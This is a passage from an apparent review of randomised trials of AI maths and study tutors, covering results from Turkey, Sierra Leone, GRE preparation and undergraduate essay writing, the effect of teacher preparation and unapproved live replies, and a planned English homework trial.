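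*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), a review of 14 randomised trials, summarises a trial with 839 Turkish high school pupils. Pupils who practised maths with ordinary GPT-4 solved more problems while they had it, but then scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam without it than pupils who had never used AI. Pupils who used a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints designed by teachers instead of solutions scored almost the same as those without AI, at −0.01. The teachers' preparation seems to have prevented the harm without anyone approving messages, but it didn't raise exam scores.

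### Trials without message approval

The largest recent test of live AI in school took place in Sierra Leone in late 2025. Google and Fab AI randomly assigned 48 maths classes, with 1,763 pupils, either to ordinary teaching or to spending half their lessons with Gemini's Guided Learning, a mode that favours questions over answers. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the other classes over about eight weeks, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The interval around this estimate is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488.

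Nobody approved Gemini's replies, but teachers planned each lesson, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards, and pupils worked in pairs. Pupils who were already good at maths benefited most. The researchers estimated that a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. Google also moved Gemini to a newer model for the last three weeks, so the trial didn't test a single fixed product. Schools that use a live service can expect similar model changes.

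Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages. If Gemini wrote half of them, checking all of its messages and finding no harm would lower the rule-of-three limit to about 53 per million, one-sixteenth of the figure for Eedi's trial.

*StudentBench* (2026) studied adults preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, rather than school maths. Its AI tutors worked live from two sets of instructions, one for planning lessons and one for teaching them. The study found that students' gains with these tutors were equivalent to gains with human tutors on video calls. Gains counted as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay within 4.09 percentage points of zero.

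Other results are less favourable. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes AI maths teaching as fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) mentions that one tool had difficulty giving high-quality feedback. Replies can therefore be largely accurate but still be poor teaching, which fits the reasons Eedi's tutors had for editing LearnLM. Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026) describes one study that hinted at benefits for struggling middle school pupils, and another in which an AI assistant lowered college students' grades.

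How students use a live model may explain some of the disagreement. In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let about half of them use ordinary AI tools. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. The gains lasted among students who had asked for explanations and faded among those who had the AI write for them. Checking each reply for errors would not have helped the second group, because they still would not have done the writing themselves.

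Most of these trials had a teacher or researcher nearby. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces a trial of Guided Learning for maths homework in up to 51 English schools in spring and summer 2027. Because the pupils, aged 13 and 14, will use it for homework, they will often have no teacher in the room.
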